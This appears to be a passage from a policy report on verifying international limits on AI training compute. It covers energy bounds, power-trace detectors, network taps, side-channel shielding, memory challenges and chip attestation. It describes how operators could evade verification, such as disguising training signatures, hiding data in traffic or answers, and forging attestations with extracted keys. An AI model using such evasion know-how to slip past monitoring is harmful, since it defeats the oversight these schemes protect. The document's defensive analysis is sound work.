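| Trusted meter and checked number format | The operator discloses energy use, the number of operations and their format | 1.16 |
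| Known clock speed and data location | The operator allows a trusted reading of how the chip runs, or locks its clock | No figure |
| Declared work rerun on the verifier's hardware | The operator submits the work itself, including the data | 0.34 |
| Hidden work restricted to two measured types | The verifier accepts that hidden work costs at least as much energy as those types | 0.071 |
| Overhead restricted to that of a chip in use | The verifier accepts that the chip was never in its cold, unused state | 0.059 |

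The second row has no figure, partly because the researchers could not vary the clock and partly because, they write, "no verifier can do this today". The chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's emissions, but none of these methods is ready to use. The next row depends on knowing the original clock speed, because a verifier who reruns the work without it is left with a β of about 1. The rest of the table therefore describes what may become possible.

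Rerunning the work also requires much more disclosure, because the operator must reveal the program and its data as well as totals and settings. Even with that disclosure, the figure of 0.34 assumes that the verifier's chips use almost the same energy per operation as the operator's. Four A100s agreed to within 2–3%, but if the chips differed by as much as the researchers think different makes might, β would be about 0.54.

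The fall in β from 0.34 to 0.071 requires nothing from the operator, because it comes entirely from an assumption about the hidden work. The original floor of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which is not useful work. Operations in a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, used at least 2.53 picojoules in the two configurations that Kimpson and colleagues measured. Using that figure as the floor is reasonable, but, as they acknowledge, the measurements don't prove that all useful work uses as much energy. In the last row, most of the remaining uncertainty is about overhead, and a trusted on-site reading of it would lower β to 0.030.

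A more relevant shortcut for the training rule is to assume that hidden training uses 16-bit numbers, since Kimpson and colleagues think that nobody could train a frontier model from scratch in 8-bit integers. This assumption lowers the top row from 1.16 to 0.66 and the rerun row from 0.34 to 0.23.

Large operators could cheat even at the bottom of the table. With a million chips, one forbidden run needs only 0.8% of a year's capacity, so if β were 0.059 for the whole fleet, the operator could fit in seven such runs. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that their figure applies to a whole fleet, since they tested single chips of one model and read the energy from the chips' own counters. An external meter would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would widen the band. An energy total is therefore useful for checking other evidence but weak as the main proof that a cluster did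 nothing else.

### Telling training from inference

A power trace shows how consumption varies over time as well as the total. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results roughly once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference usually has no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) search for this rhythm with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a faint signal as its frequency drifts. In simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without such a run.

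The most effective disguise the researchers tried escaped detection in 73% of the five-minute recordings. Monitoring for a full day still caught 87% of the runs that used it, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run, and in a small training experiment the disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result. The detection rates come from a simulation. Its training half draws on published measurements, but the researchers have not compared its inference half with real traces. Other workloads can also produce a similar rhythm, including bulk evaluations of a model and fine-tuning that an agreement permits.

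Studies that measured closer to the chip used real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip, at ten million samples a second. Their classifier used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in the examples used to fit it. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings to classify jobs only as training or not, and reached 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training jobs as training. Both classifiers are random forests, a standard technique that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees.

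Disguise reduces these figures considerably. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads, even with truthful readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught their hardest disguise only 48–88% of the time. Adding a check for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised this to at least 98%, though they designed the check with that disguise in mind. Their four disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. An operator with spare chips may well accept that slowdown, and a real operator would also think of other disguises.

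In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier records the current during permitted work and then flags whatever looks different, so it does not need to anticipate how training might be disguised. On one H200, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of the 20,000 chips in the training example gave false alarms at that rate, the verifier would receive about 2,300 an hour, so it would have to combine evidence from many chips before accusing anyone.

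The method also depends on the reference recording, and the verifier needs temporary access to the operator's chips to make it. If the recording leaves out a permitted job, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly, so the verifier notices the problem. If the recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Testing the monitor on known training exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson used a small model and a short list of jobs. A working data centre, where engineers change the software every week, would need frequent new recordings.

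None of these detectors estimates the size of a model or a training run, although the training rule is entirely about size. The memory reading gives a rough upper limit on the model's size, since the weights have to fit in memory, but software can reserve more memory than it needs. To estimate the size of a run from a facility meter, the verifier has to use the energy total, which has a wide margin of error.

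### What the traces give away

Rahman and Tajdari call telemetry "privacy-preserving" because the agreed disclosure doesn't include weights, training data or settings, but telemetry can still leak information. A detector that identifies training by its repeating pattern also measures how long each training step takes. According to Kimpson and colleagues, this depends on the model's size, the amount of data per step, how the operator divides the work among chips, and the network. A rival couldn't work out all of these from the step time alone, but one who already knew most of them could estimate the rest.

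The rhythm changes when hardware has problems. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so overheating or a congested link can cut the speed by tens of percent for seconds to hours. A trace detailed enough to track these changes could therefore also record the operator's technical problems. Sudden drops would reveal outages, and the start and end of each run would show how long the operator's experiments last and how often it abandons one.

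Probes on individual chips could expose more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the design of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical emissions. One attack recovered a network's structure from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable, which is also what their own probe measures. They also cite work that reconstructed users' text from the order in which a model uses its specialised sub-networks, although a power probe would first have to detect that order. These attacks used different equipment on different targets, so they don't show that a treaty probe would leak a frontier model spread over thousands of chips. But the verification studies measured what their sensors can detect and didn't test for leakage, so operators have good reason to assume the worst until someone does.

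### Averaging and delay

An obvious way to protect the operator's secrets is to give the verifier less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, but at the facility meter, detection drops quickly as the averaging period grows. Kimpson and colleagues found that averaging over half a second still allows 94% of undisguised training runs to be detected. With one-second averages the rate falls to 32%, because one second covers about a whole training step and the high-power and low-power phases cancel out. Sampling only once a second reduces detection by a similar amount. The verifier recognizes training by the length of its steps, which the operator wants to keep secret, so averaging that hides the step length also removes the verifier's evidence.

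The verifier needs only totals to calculate the energy bound, but the bound depends on the period each total covers. Suppose an A100 runs declared work at full capacity every other day and is idle in between. With daily declarations and daily totals, the formula allows no hidden work on the busy days and up to 0.26 of capacity on the idle days, an average of 0.13. If the verifier gets only a monthly total, the chip appears half busy throughout and β rises to 1.0. The tighter bound requires the operator to disclose its daily work schedule.

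Delaying the readings protects some secrets better than others. If they arrive a month late, a rival can no longer use them to watch a military operation as it happens, though it can still compare their dates with the operation's afterwards. The operator would have to commit to the readings when they are taken, so that it couldn't change them before release. A month's delay would still leave time to stop the forbidden run, but six months would not. Information about a model's design stays valuable for more than a month, so a delay that short does little to protect it.

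The operator also has to trust that the meter averages as promised. A device that records everything but reports only averages could leak the full trace if the verifier had tampered with it. A simple analogue filter in front of the recorder, which both sides could inspect, would be safer because the fine detail would never reach the device's memory. The analysis could also run on site and release only an alarm. Cankaya proposes this for other sensors, which monitor for hidden radio or acoustic transmissions.

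Cankaya also doubts that coarse totals, such as the number of training operations or the split between training and inference, would be enough to guard against covert AI work, even if they were accurate. An agreement may allow a model to be used for some purposes but not others, and power meter readings are unlikely to show whether the model is writing advertisements or helping to plan a cyberattack.

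## Network taps and fingerprinted traffic

The text that enters and leaves a model's cluster reveals what the model is working on. A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, so unlike a power meter, it can capture that text. But a full copy would contain customers' questions, the model's answers and sometimes the weights. The main designs therefore send the verifier only hashes of the traffic and leave the traffic with the operator.

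### One request, step by step

The fullest design is in Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. In this design, a boundary surrounds a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, and data may cross it only on monitored cables. Suppose a customer asks a model running on these chips to summarise a contract.

1. The request arrives as packets, small bundles of data that each begin with a header containing addresses and sequence numbers. The chips produce the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and it leaves on the same cable.
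2. At the boundary, an optical splitter divides the light in the cable. One part continues on its way and the other enters the verifier's tap.
3. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets. Nobody can load new software onto it, because its circuits are fixed, and it doesn't distinguish the contract from an engineer's maintenance session or another customer's file.
4. The hashes leave on a separate fibre and both sides store them. Each side notes the arrival times itself, since a time stamp from the tap could carry hidden information in its last digits.
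5. The operator keeps the plaintext, or enough information to reproduce it exactly, and writes a register that matches hashes to pieces of work.
6. Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator must take the matching plaintext into the auditing environment, which releases only a verdict.

| Moment | The operator holds | The verifier holds |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has left the cluster | The contract, the summary and all other traffic | Nothing yet, although its tap inside the building has handled a copy of the traffic |
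| The hashes have arrived | The traffic, the hashes and their arrival times | The hashes and their arrival times |
| The operator has written its register | The same, plus a detailed register | The hashes and, if the parties agree, broad labels such as "answer to a customer" |
| The verifier has challenged some hashes | The same, plus the verdict | The hashes, any labels and the verdict |

The groups of packets don't follow file boundaries, so without the labels the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting a complete file. The auditing environment can check each label against the plaintext, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator to label the traffic correctly.

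Even bare hashes show how busy the cluster is if each one covers the same amount of traffic, because the number arriving per second then tracks activity much as a power meter would. Sending the hashes in batches blurs the timing, but the operator would have to add dummy traffic to hide the total volume.

A verifier may also be able to guess what a hash covers, as it could with an unprotected chip count. A single token in a predictable format has only about 200,000 possible values, the size of the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could, in a month, recover any meaningful text shorter than about seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

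### Checking the other side's device

The tap belongs to the verifier but handles the operator's secrets, so the operator will want proof that it sends out only correct hashes. In the working paper, the operator puts a second splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre and receives the same data as the verifier. The operator already has the original traffic, so it can compute the hashes itself and compare them with what the tap sent. If the tap included part of a weight file in its output, the two would not match.

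A malicious tap could still send the right hashes and hide a message in the light itself, for example in tiny delays or an extra wavelength. The operator therefore adds a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light on the operator's own schedule, so that only the bits of the hashes get through.

The verifier now depends on a relay that belongs to the operator and might alter or drop hashes. A third splitter solves this by returning a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's device, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent.

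This way, neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Both sides still have to trust the wiring and the people who guard it, so Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* is slightly too optimistic in saying that the approach needs only trust in physics and basic cryptography. But the parts they must jointly inspect are simple. One common type of splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

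A tap can still leak a little information if it is rigged to send a wrong hash. The operator will notice the error, but it can still reveal one bit to the verifier. The parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

### A gateway that rewrites packets

An operator might also hide messages in permitted traffic to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that combines a tap with a filter against such messages. It sits at the edge of the data centre, just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption that protects traffic on the internet.

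Packet headers contain fields whose values the sender can choose freely. An operator that chooses between two values in each of 1,000 packets a second can send a hidden kilobit a second. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing carries much less information.

Whoever supplies the random numbers could hide a message in them, so both sides contribute. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it with a hash. Both then reveal and combine their numbers, and the result is random as long as at least one side chose at random. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk to avoid delaying the traffic. Each side can check through its own splitter that the gateway used the right ones.

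Nobody has built this gateway. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle. The Frankfurt stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to capture and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University have built a header-rewriting filter for fast links, but that filter was designed for an owner who trusts it. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months.

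### Where to put the taps

Cankaya (2026), in *Research Note*, compares three positions for a tap. The cheapest is the outer link between the data centre and the world. A unit of 256 chips serving customers produces about 385,000 tokens a second, and each token takes up about 250 bytes with its packaging, so the unit sends about 0.8 gigabits a second (Gb/s). For 200,000 chips, the total is about 600 Gb/s. Even if other traffic made this 100 times higher, the equipment would cost about $885,000, around 0.01% of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre.

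Inside the building, some links connect the chips to the disks, and others connect the chips to one another. The links between chips mostly carry tensors, the large arrays of numbers that a model calculates with.

| Tap position | Traffic for 256 chips | Estimated share of data-centre cost | Assurance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer link | 0.8 Gb/s of answers, plus requests, files and commands | About 0.01% or less | Shows what users asked for and what left the building, but gives little direct evidence of training | Hashes; challenged conversations and files enter the auditing environment |
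| Storage links | Training data, weights and saved versions of models; the taps need capacity for about 3,000 Gb/s | 0.3–0.5% | Shows which models and data the chips loaded and when they saved a new version | Hashes; challenged training data and weights enter the auditing environment |
| Links between units | Up to 205,000 Gb/s, mostly tensors | 0.2–1.5%, with random sampling | Gives direct evidence of large training runs, with some blind spots | Possibly the captured tensors themselves, with labels |

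The links between units matter most for the training rule, because the chips in a large run exchange results over them about once a second, which they couldn't do over the outer link. But these links can carry more than 250,000 times as much data as a unit sends to customers, so recording everything is infeasible. Cankaya would put a splitter on every link and connect one link at a time to a recorder that captures about 0.01% of the traffic. The links would be chosen at random, so the operator couldn't predict which comes next. A 145-day run makes about 12.5 million exchanges, so a recorder that catches one in 10,000 would still capture about 1,250 of them.

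This assurance requires more disclosure than monitoring the outer link does. The operator can't store this much traffic, so it couldn't produce the plaintext for an old hash, and the recorder may have to keep the captured tensors instead. Each tensor also needs labels for its job, model layer and training step, because otherwise nobody could match it to the declared work. Together, these labels would help a spy reconstruct how the operator divides a model among its chips.

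Splitters can also disrupt the network by taking some light from links that have little to spare. Cankaya expects even a small loss to measurably raise the failure rate across a large fleet.

Some hardware largely escapes this kind of tap. Nvidia's newer racks join 72 chips with copper cables, whose traffic an optical splitter can't copy. Tapping copper would require help from equipment makers and at least a year of preparation. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single pod. According to the research note, an entire frontier training run could fit within one pod and never cross a tap placed between pods.

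A simpler option is to restrict the speed of the links between chips so that they can run a model but not train one. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference, and it describes taps as the more involved method. A speed limit doesn't require copying traffic, but it doesn't show what a model is being used for. An operator also couldn't accept a limit on a cluster where it has permission to train.

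The working paper sets a cost target of less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Taps at all three positions would cost about 0.5% to 2% of the data centre's cost. These estimates include the tapping equipment but not guards, inspections or the auditing environment.

### Work that stays inside

A tap on the outer link stops the results of hidden work from leaving, but it doesn't stop the work itself. An operator could train a forbidden model on declared chips, keep it on disks inside the boundary and use it there. The gateway also does little to stop secret instructions from entering, because customers may write anything in a request and an operator can pose as a customer.

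An operator could send the results out hidden in ordinary answers, because a model can often phrase an answer in several ways and the choice of words can serve as a code. The verifier can limit this by rerunning the request, but if the rerun tolerates small rounding differences, the operator can still hide about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips at full load could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer, and exact reruns would remove most of the leak.

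The research note estimates the hidden capacity of a well-controlled outer link at only about 100 bits a second, 400,000 times less than the other estimate. It says this figure needs testing against real traffic and is the most important unknown in deciding whether outer taps are enough on their own. Because the two estimates differ so widely, a verifier shouldn't rely on the outer tap until exact reruns work in practice.

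### Shielding and noise

Data can also leave without using the network cables, for example as radio waves or sound, or through power lines and cooling water. Blocking every such path completely would be extremely expensive, so MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes limiting the leakage to a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, sending out a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years.

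The target relies on a law of information theory:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum number of bits a channel can carry per second, B is the width of its frequency band, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. To limit a one-gigahertz band to one kilobit per second, the defender must make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal enclosures and electrical filters reduce S, and transmitters that broadcast random noise raise N. Because the verifier generates the noise, it can subtract that noise from its own sensor readings and check for anything left over. Inspectors search the servers for transmitters and other parts that don't belong there.

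MIRI estimates that parts for a group of eight racks would cost $35,000–150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks for a thorough search could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The estimates come from a three-week survey of published research, and the author expects governments to want a prototype and hostile testing first.

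Small leaks also add up. At 72 chips to a rack, the 20,000 chips of the training example would fill about 35 such groups. If every group leaked 5 kilobits a second, a terabyte would take about a year and a half to leave, which is slow but no longer absurd. The target protects against the removal of weights but not of a secret model's answers, because even one kilobit a second carries nearly 11 megabytes a day, or several thousand pages of text.

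### Memory challenges

Timed memory challenges test for hidden work that stays inside the boundary. A model has to be in memory to run, so a machine whose memory is completely full of other data can't be running one. In Cankaya's working paper, these challenges are an optional addition to the taps.

The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress, then requests the contents of randomly chosen positions and times the replies. If the operator has kept part of the memory for a secret model, the machine must fetch the missing data from somewhere else, which takes longer. Its own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), a neighbouring server's memory in 1,000–2,000, and very fast disks in about 3,000. If 1% of the memory held something else, checking about 300 positions would reveal it with 95% probability, provided the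 timing is precise enough to show every late reply.

Filling the memory also erases whatever was there, and the verifier can extend the wipe to the disks. A hidden training run would then have to start again or reload its saved progress from a device that the inspectors missed. The method reveals very little, because the data is random and the verifier learns only the size and speed of the memory. The machines lose working time during a wipe, which the working paper estimates would take tens of minutes for the memory of a group of machines and hours for their disks. A half-hour wipe each week would take up 0.3% of the chips' time, and a five-hour wipe about 3%.

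Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Until someone does, the operator may have to unplug the fast links between servers during the test. Disks may also have spare capacity that a wipe can't reach.

### Unexplained traffic, installation and storage

The taps give strong assurance only if the operator can account for nearly everything that leaves, and real data centres send out much besides answers to customers, such as maintenance sessions, error logs and temperature readings. Cankaya lists as open questions what this traffic consists of and how much of it an operator could reproduce on demand. Even small exceptions are dangerous, because if 0.1% of the model cluster's 40 gigabytes a second went unexplained, a terabyte could leave in seven hours. Cankaya and colleagues propose writing rules to restrict unverifiable data,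 such as a limit on temperature readings, and checking the hashed records for violations.

Even with no exceptions, the verifier would need about 10,000 checks a day for a 95% chance of catching a one-terabyte file, because a file that size is about 0.03% of that cluster's daily traffic.

Each side has reason to distrust the other's technicians during installation. The operator would be letting a rival's device into its building, next to its most sensitive cables, and the verifier would have to make sure that nobody bypassed the device with another cable. The working paper doesn't settle how to install the taps securely or how to power them. It also doesn't settle how a device should raise the alarm when the two sides' processors disagree, since either side might want to silence it. Operators will insist on spare equipment, because a broken tap on a unit's only link would cut off its customers,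 and a unit in the research note's example earns $100,000 a day.

Storing a year of plaintext is affordable. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes, and the disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of hashes. Both storage figures assume very wasteful packaging, and better formats could reduce them by orders of magnitude.

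The contents of the archive are a bigger problem than its price. It would hold customers' conversations and perhaps copies of model weights in one place, which would make it an attractive target for theft. Privacy-minded AI services often promise to delete conversations immediately, and the operator would have to break that promise or exclude those customers from the monitored cluster. Deleting everything after a few weeks would reduce the risk, but the verifier could then no longer re-examine old records with better software. Cankaya counts this re-examination as a strength of the design because a cheat can't know what future software will detect.

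No independent team has yet attacked a complete system of this kind, so the evidence for its security comes from calculations, a software simulation and experience with separate parts. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first trial with one inference server, one gateway and one verification server, which would be enough for hired attackers to start trying to get data past the tap.

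## Trusted hardware: chips that vouch for their own use

With taps and power meters, the verifier observes a chip from outside and has to infer what it did. If the chip recorded its own work and signed the record, the verifier would have much less to infer, and the operator wouldn't have to let a rival's equipment into its server hall. Chipmakers already sell similar features, which give companies that rent computers in someone else's building proof that the owner hasn't altered their software and can't read their data. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes how Apple, Google and WhatsApp use these features for private AI services, and considers whether a treaty could build on them.

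### From the chip to the verifier

Suppose an operator has to show a verifier that a model passed a safety evaluation. Both have read the evaluation program and agreed on its hash, and the operator has committed to the model's weights. The verifier wants only a statement that this program ran on this model and produced this score.

The statement depends on a secret number, the device key, which the chipmaker burns into each chip at the factory. The chip can sign messages with the key, but no software is supposed to be able to read it. Only a holder of the key can make a valid signature, which anyone can then check.

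When the server starts, it follows a procedure called secure boot. The chip first runs a short program that the factory stored in read-only memory. This program loads the firmware (the basic software that sets up the hardware) after checking that an approved party, usually the chipmaker, has signed it. The firmware checks the next program in the same way, and the checks continue up to the operating system. If a program's signature is missing, the machine does not run it.

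Secure boot limits what can run, but the verifier is far away and needs evidence of what did run. The chip therefore keeps a running fingerprint. It starts from a fixed value R₀ and updates it before each program starts:

Rᵢ = hash(Rᵢ₋₁, hash(programᵢ))

The final value depends on every program in the chain and their order. Later software can extend the chain but can't undo a step, so an operator that inserts an altered program gets the wrong value.

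The evaluation program then starts inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. The hardware encrypts the program's memory, so the operator's administrators see only scrambled data. The verifier can send encrypted test questions that are decrypted only after the environment has proved that it is running the agreed program. This stops the operator from training the model on the questions. If the machine belongs to someone else, the operator can protect its weights in the same way.

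When the evaluation ends, the chip issues an attestation, a short report containing the running fingerprint, the firmware version, the hash of the weights, the score and a random number that the verifier sent beforehand. The random number shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. The chip signs the report with a key that its device key has certified, and a certificate from the chipmaker confirms that the device key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with those it already holds.

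### A good bargain on paper

The verifier sees a score and a few hashes, while the weights, code and customer data stay where they were. Inspectors would have to read a great deal of confidential material to reach the same conclusion. The check also requires no visit or extra equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used existing hardware of this kind to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

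Even when the signature is genuine, the fingerprint covers only what the chip hashed, and a program can behave very differently depending on its settings. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's design. If the fingerprint leaves out a setting that turns off a safety filter, the attestation looks correct whether the filter is on or off. The verifier also has to know that the program it read is the one the chip hashed. That requires rebuilding the same file from the source code, which commercial software often doesn't allow.

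The most serious gap for the training rule is that a machine can run two protected environments side by side, and a truthful attestation from one reveals nothing about the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second. If the operator diverts 1% of that capacity, the hidden work reaches 10^24 operations in about 100 days. The training rule's threshold is 100 times higher, but a large enough operator could reach it in the same way. Attestations about particular jobs therefore don't replace compute accounting.

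### Trust in the chipmaker

The verifier accepts an attestation because the chipmaker has certified the key that signed it. Anyone who controls the chipmaker's signing keys can certify a key stored on an ordinary laptop, and the laptop can then produce reports with valid signatures about a training run that never took place. Gloria Z considers this dependence on chipmakers the hardest part of the scheme to accept. The parties must also trust whoever designed the chip, the factory that made it and the firm that packaged it, because any of them could have added a hidden function.

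In a cloud contract this is usually tolerable, since the customer and the data centre's owner both buy from a chipmaker that neither controls. Rival states have no such neutral supplier, so the chipmaker's home state always has the advantage. If an American chip runs in a Chinese data centre, the United States has some reason to trust its signatures, but China has reason to fear the chip. If the same model of chip runs in an American data centre, China is the verifier and would have to trust reports certified by a company that the American government can pressure. The United States would face the same problem with Huawei's chips in China.

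An operator's main fear is a back door, a hidden way into the chip that would let an outsider read its data or switch it off. Published proposals give this fear some substance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a scheme called offline licensing, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance if nobody renews its licence. Another design would scatter thousands of tiny off-switches across the chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Such devices would enforce an agreement as well as verify it, but a state would be unwise to buy AI chips that a rival could disable in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which the operator grants its own licences through a few designated chips and the verifier only watches the requests.

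China raised this fear publicly on July 31, 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company sold to Chinese customers. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the agency said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown was already mature. In CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Nvidia spokesperson denies that its chips have back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Nvidia repeated the denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* and added that chips should never have such features.

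The quoted passages do not identify a particular flaw in the H20, and the regulator may have had commercial or diplomatic motives. But Nvidia had no way to settle the matter, because a company can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors has no hidden function. A treaty that relied on the same chips would face the same objection, even if none of them had a hidden function.

The verifier has to worry that the operator may have tampered with the chips. The operator owns the building and can work on them for as long as it likes, and most commercial products were designed to withstand much less. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken commercial trusted execution environments. An operator who extracts a signing key can forge attestations that pass the verifier's cryptographic checks. The effect on secrecy depends on who has the machine. If it is in the operator's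 own building, the secrets at risk are mainly the verifier's test questions and the data of customers who were promised privacy. If the operator sends its weights to a machine that the verifier or a third party controls, the weights are at risk too.

Ansari argues that even a state could not tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and that a back door inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious threat because it would affect a whole production run. The difficulty of tampering with chips individually makes large violations harder to hide than the general weakness suggests. A key stolen from one chip can be used to falsify only that chip's records. If the operator in the training example had to account for every chip's time, it would need the keys of about 20,000 chips to hide the forbidden run, unless it found a flaw it could exploit through software or obtained certificates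 for false keys from the chipmaker. A state with influence over its own chipmaker would probably choose the certificates.

### Certificates, logs, locations and enclosures

Several mechanisms use these building blocks, and they vary in what they disclose. The last column of the table gives Ansari's ratings. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "needs research" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

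| Mechanism | Agreed disclosure | Main weakness | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Hashes of the code, data and model; possibly chip-hours | The operator may disguise what the data is | Near-term on commercial hardware; needs research for use against a rival state |
| Usage logs | Number of operations | Existing counters are easy to manipulate, and detailed ones leak secrets | Needs research |
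| Location checks | Rough position of each chip | No evidence of what the chip is doing | Near-term in software; needs research in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on the rule; may be a single verdict | One small processor guards everything | Needs research |

A workload certificate is an attestation about a whole job, for example that a particular model came from particular code and data. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which the operator labels each job as training or inference and states where in memory the weights and data will be. Software loaded through secure boot then checks whether the job behaves as declared. In training, for instance, the chips should repeatedly combine their updates to the weights. An operator could still try to hide a forbidden model inside output that looks harmless, and detecting this reliably remains an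 unsolved problem.

The set of certificates must also be complete. If each chip securely counts the certificates it has issued, the verifier can notice when the operator withholds one. The certificates could also state how many chip-hours each job took, so the verifier could check the total against the known number of chips. A doctored chip in a cluster of unmodified ones could take part in a training run and leave no record, so the unmodified chips would need to check that their neighbours run the required software before exchanging data with them.

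This system demands a lot of a run on 20,000 chips. Ansari, citing an earlier design paper, reports that protected environments on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. In June 2026, Gloria Z described support for protected environments as less mature on AI chips than on ordinary processors, but growing. Evaluating one model is therefore a more realistic first use than certifying a frontier training run.

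Usage logs contain less information. A meter on the chip would count its operations, the quantity that the training rule limits, without revealing the model's design. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. But Nvidia intended them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. Here too, more detailed logs leak more information. Gloria Z cites an attack in which researchers used performance counters to recover secrets from a protected environment.

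A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in southern Malaysia and a landmark in Singapore gets its reply after four milliseconds. The chip is then within 600 kilometres, so it can't be in mainland China. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply but can't make it seem closer. The exception is an operator that has extracted the device key and put a copy in Malaysia.

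The check reveals the chip's rough position and whether it is switched on and connected. Using several landmarks together would narrow the position, which might matter to a state that wants to keep the location of a military data centre secret. Clusters cut off from the internet for security could not respond to the check. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmarks would be enough, and that setting them up and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

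Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees combine several of these functions in a separate device. Ansari describes a design by Petrie and colleagues in which a small "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. The processor can count operations, record hashes of the training data and produce evidence that certain operations did not happen. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and may permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

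A single hardened box is easier to protect than functions spread across a chip, and the two sides could build its processor from published designs that anyone can examine. But the processor has access to everything the chip receives and sends, so a back door in it would expose all of that data. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the box would slow the chip. The box's designers believe some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. They also doubt states would accept fully automatic enforcement, partly because it would look like a violation of sovereignty.

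Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. The total is five and a half to eight years. Until then, most data centres would contain chips without the required features, and the verifier would need another way to check them. Ansari also warns that the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, which may no longer be true by the time the mechanisms are ready.

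### Location checks in American law

Location checks have come closest to adoption, as a way to enforce export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method has worked in a demonstration on H100 chips and relies on an identity function that modern AI chips already have. In its AI Action Plan, the White House also called on the government to explore location verification.

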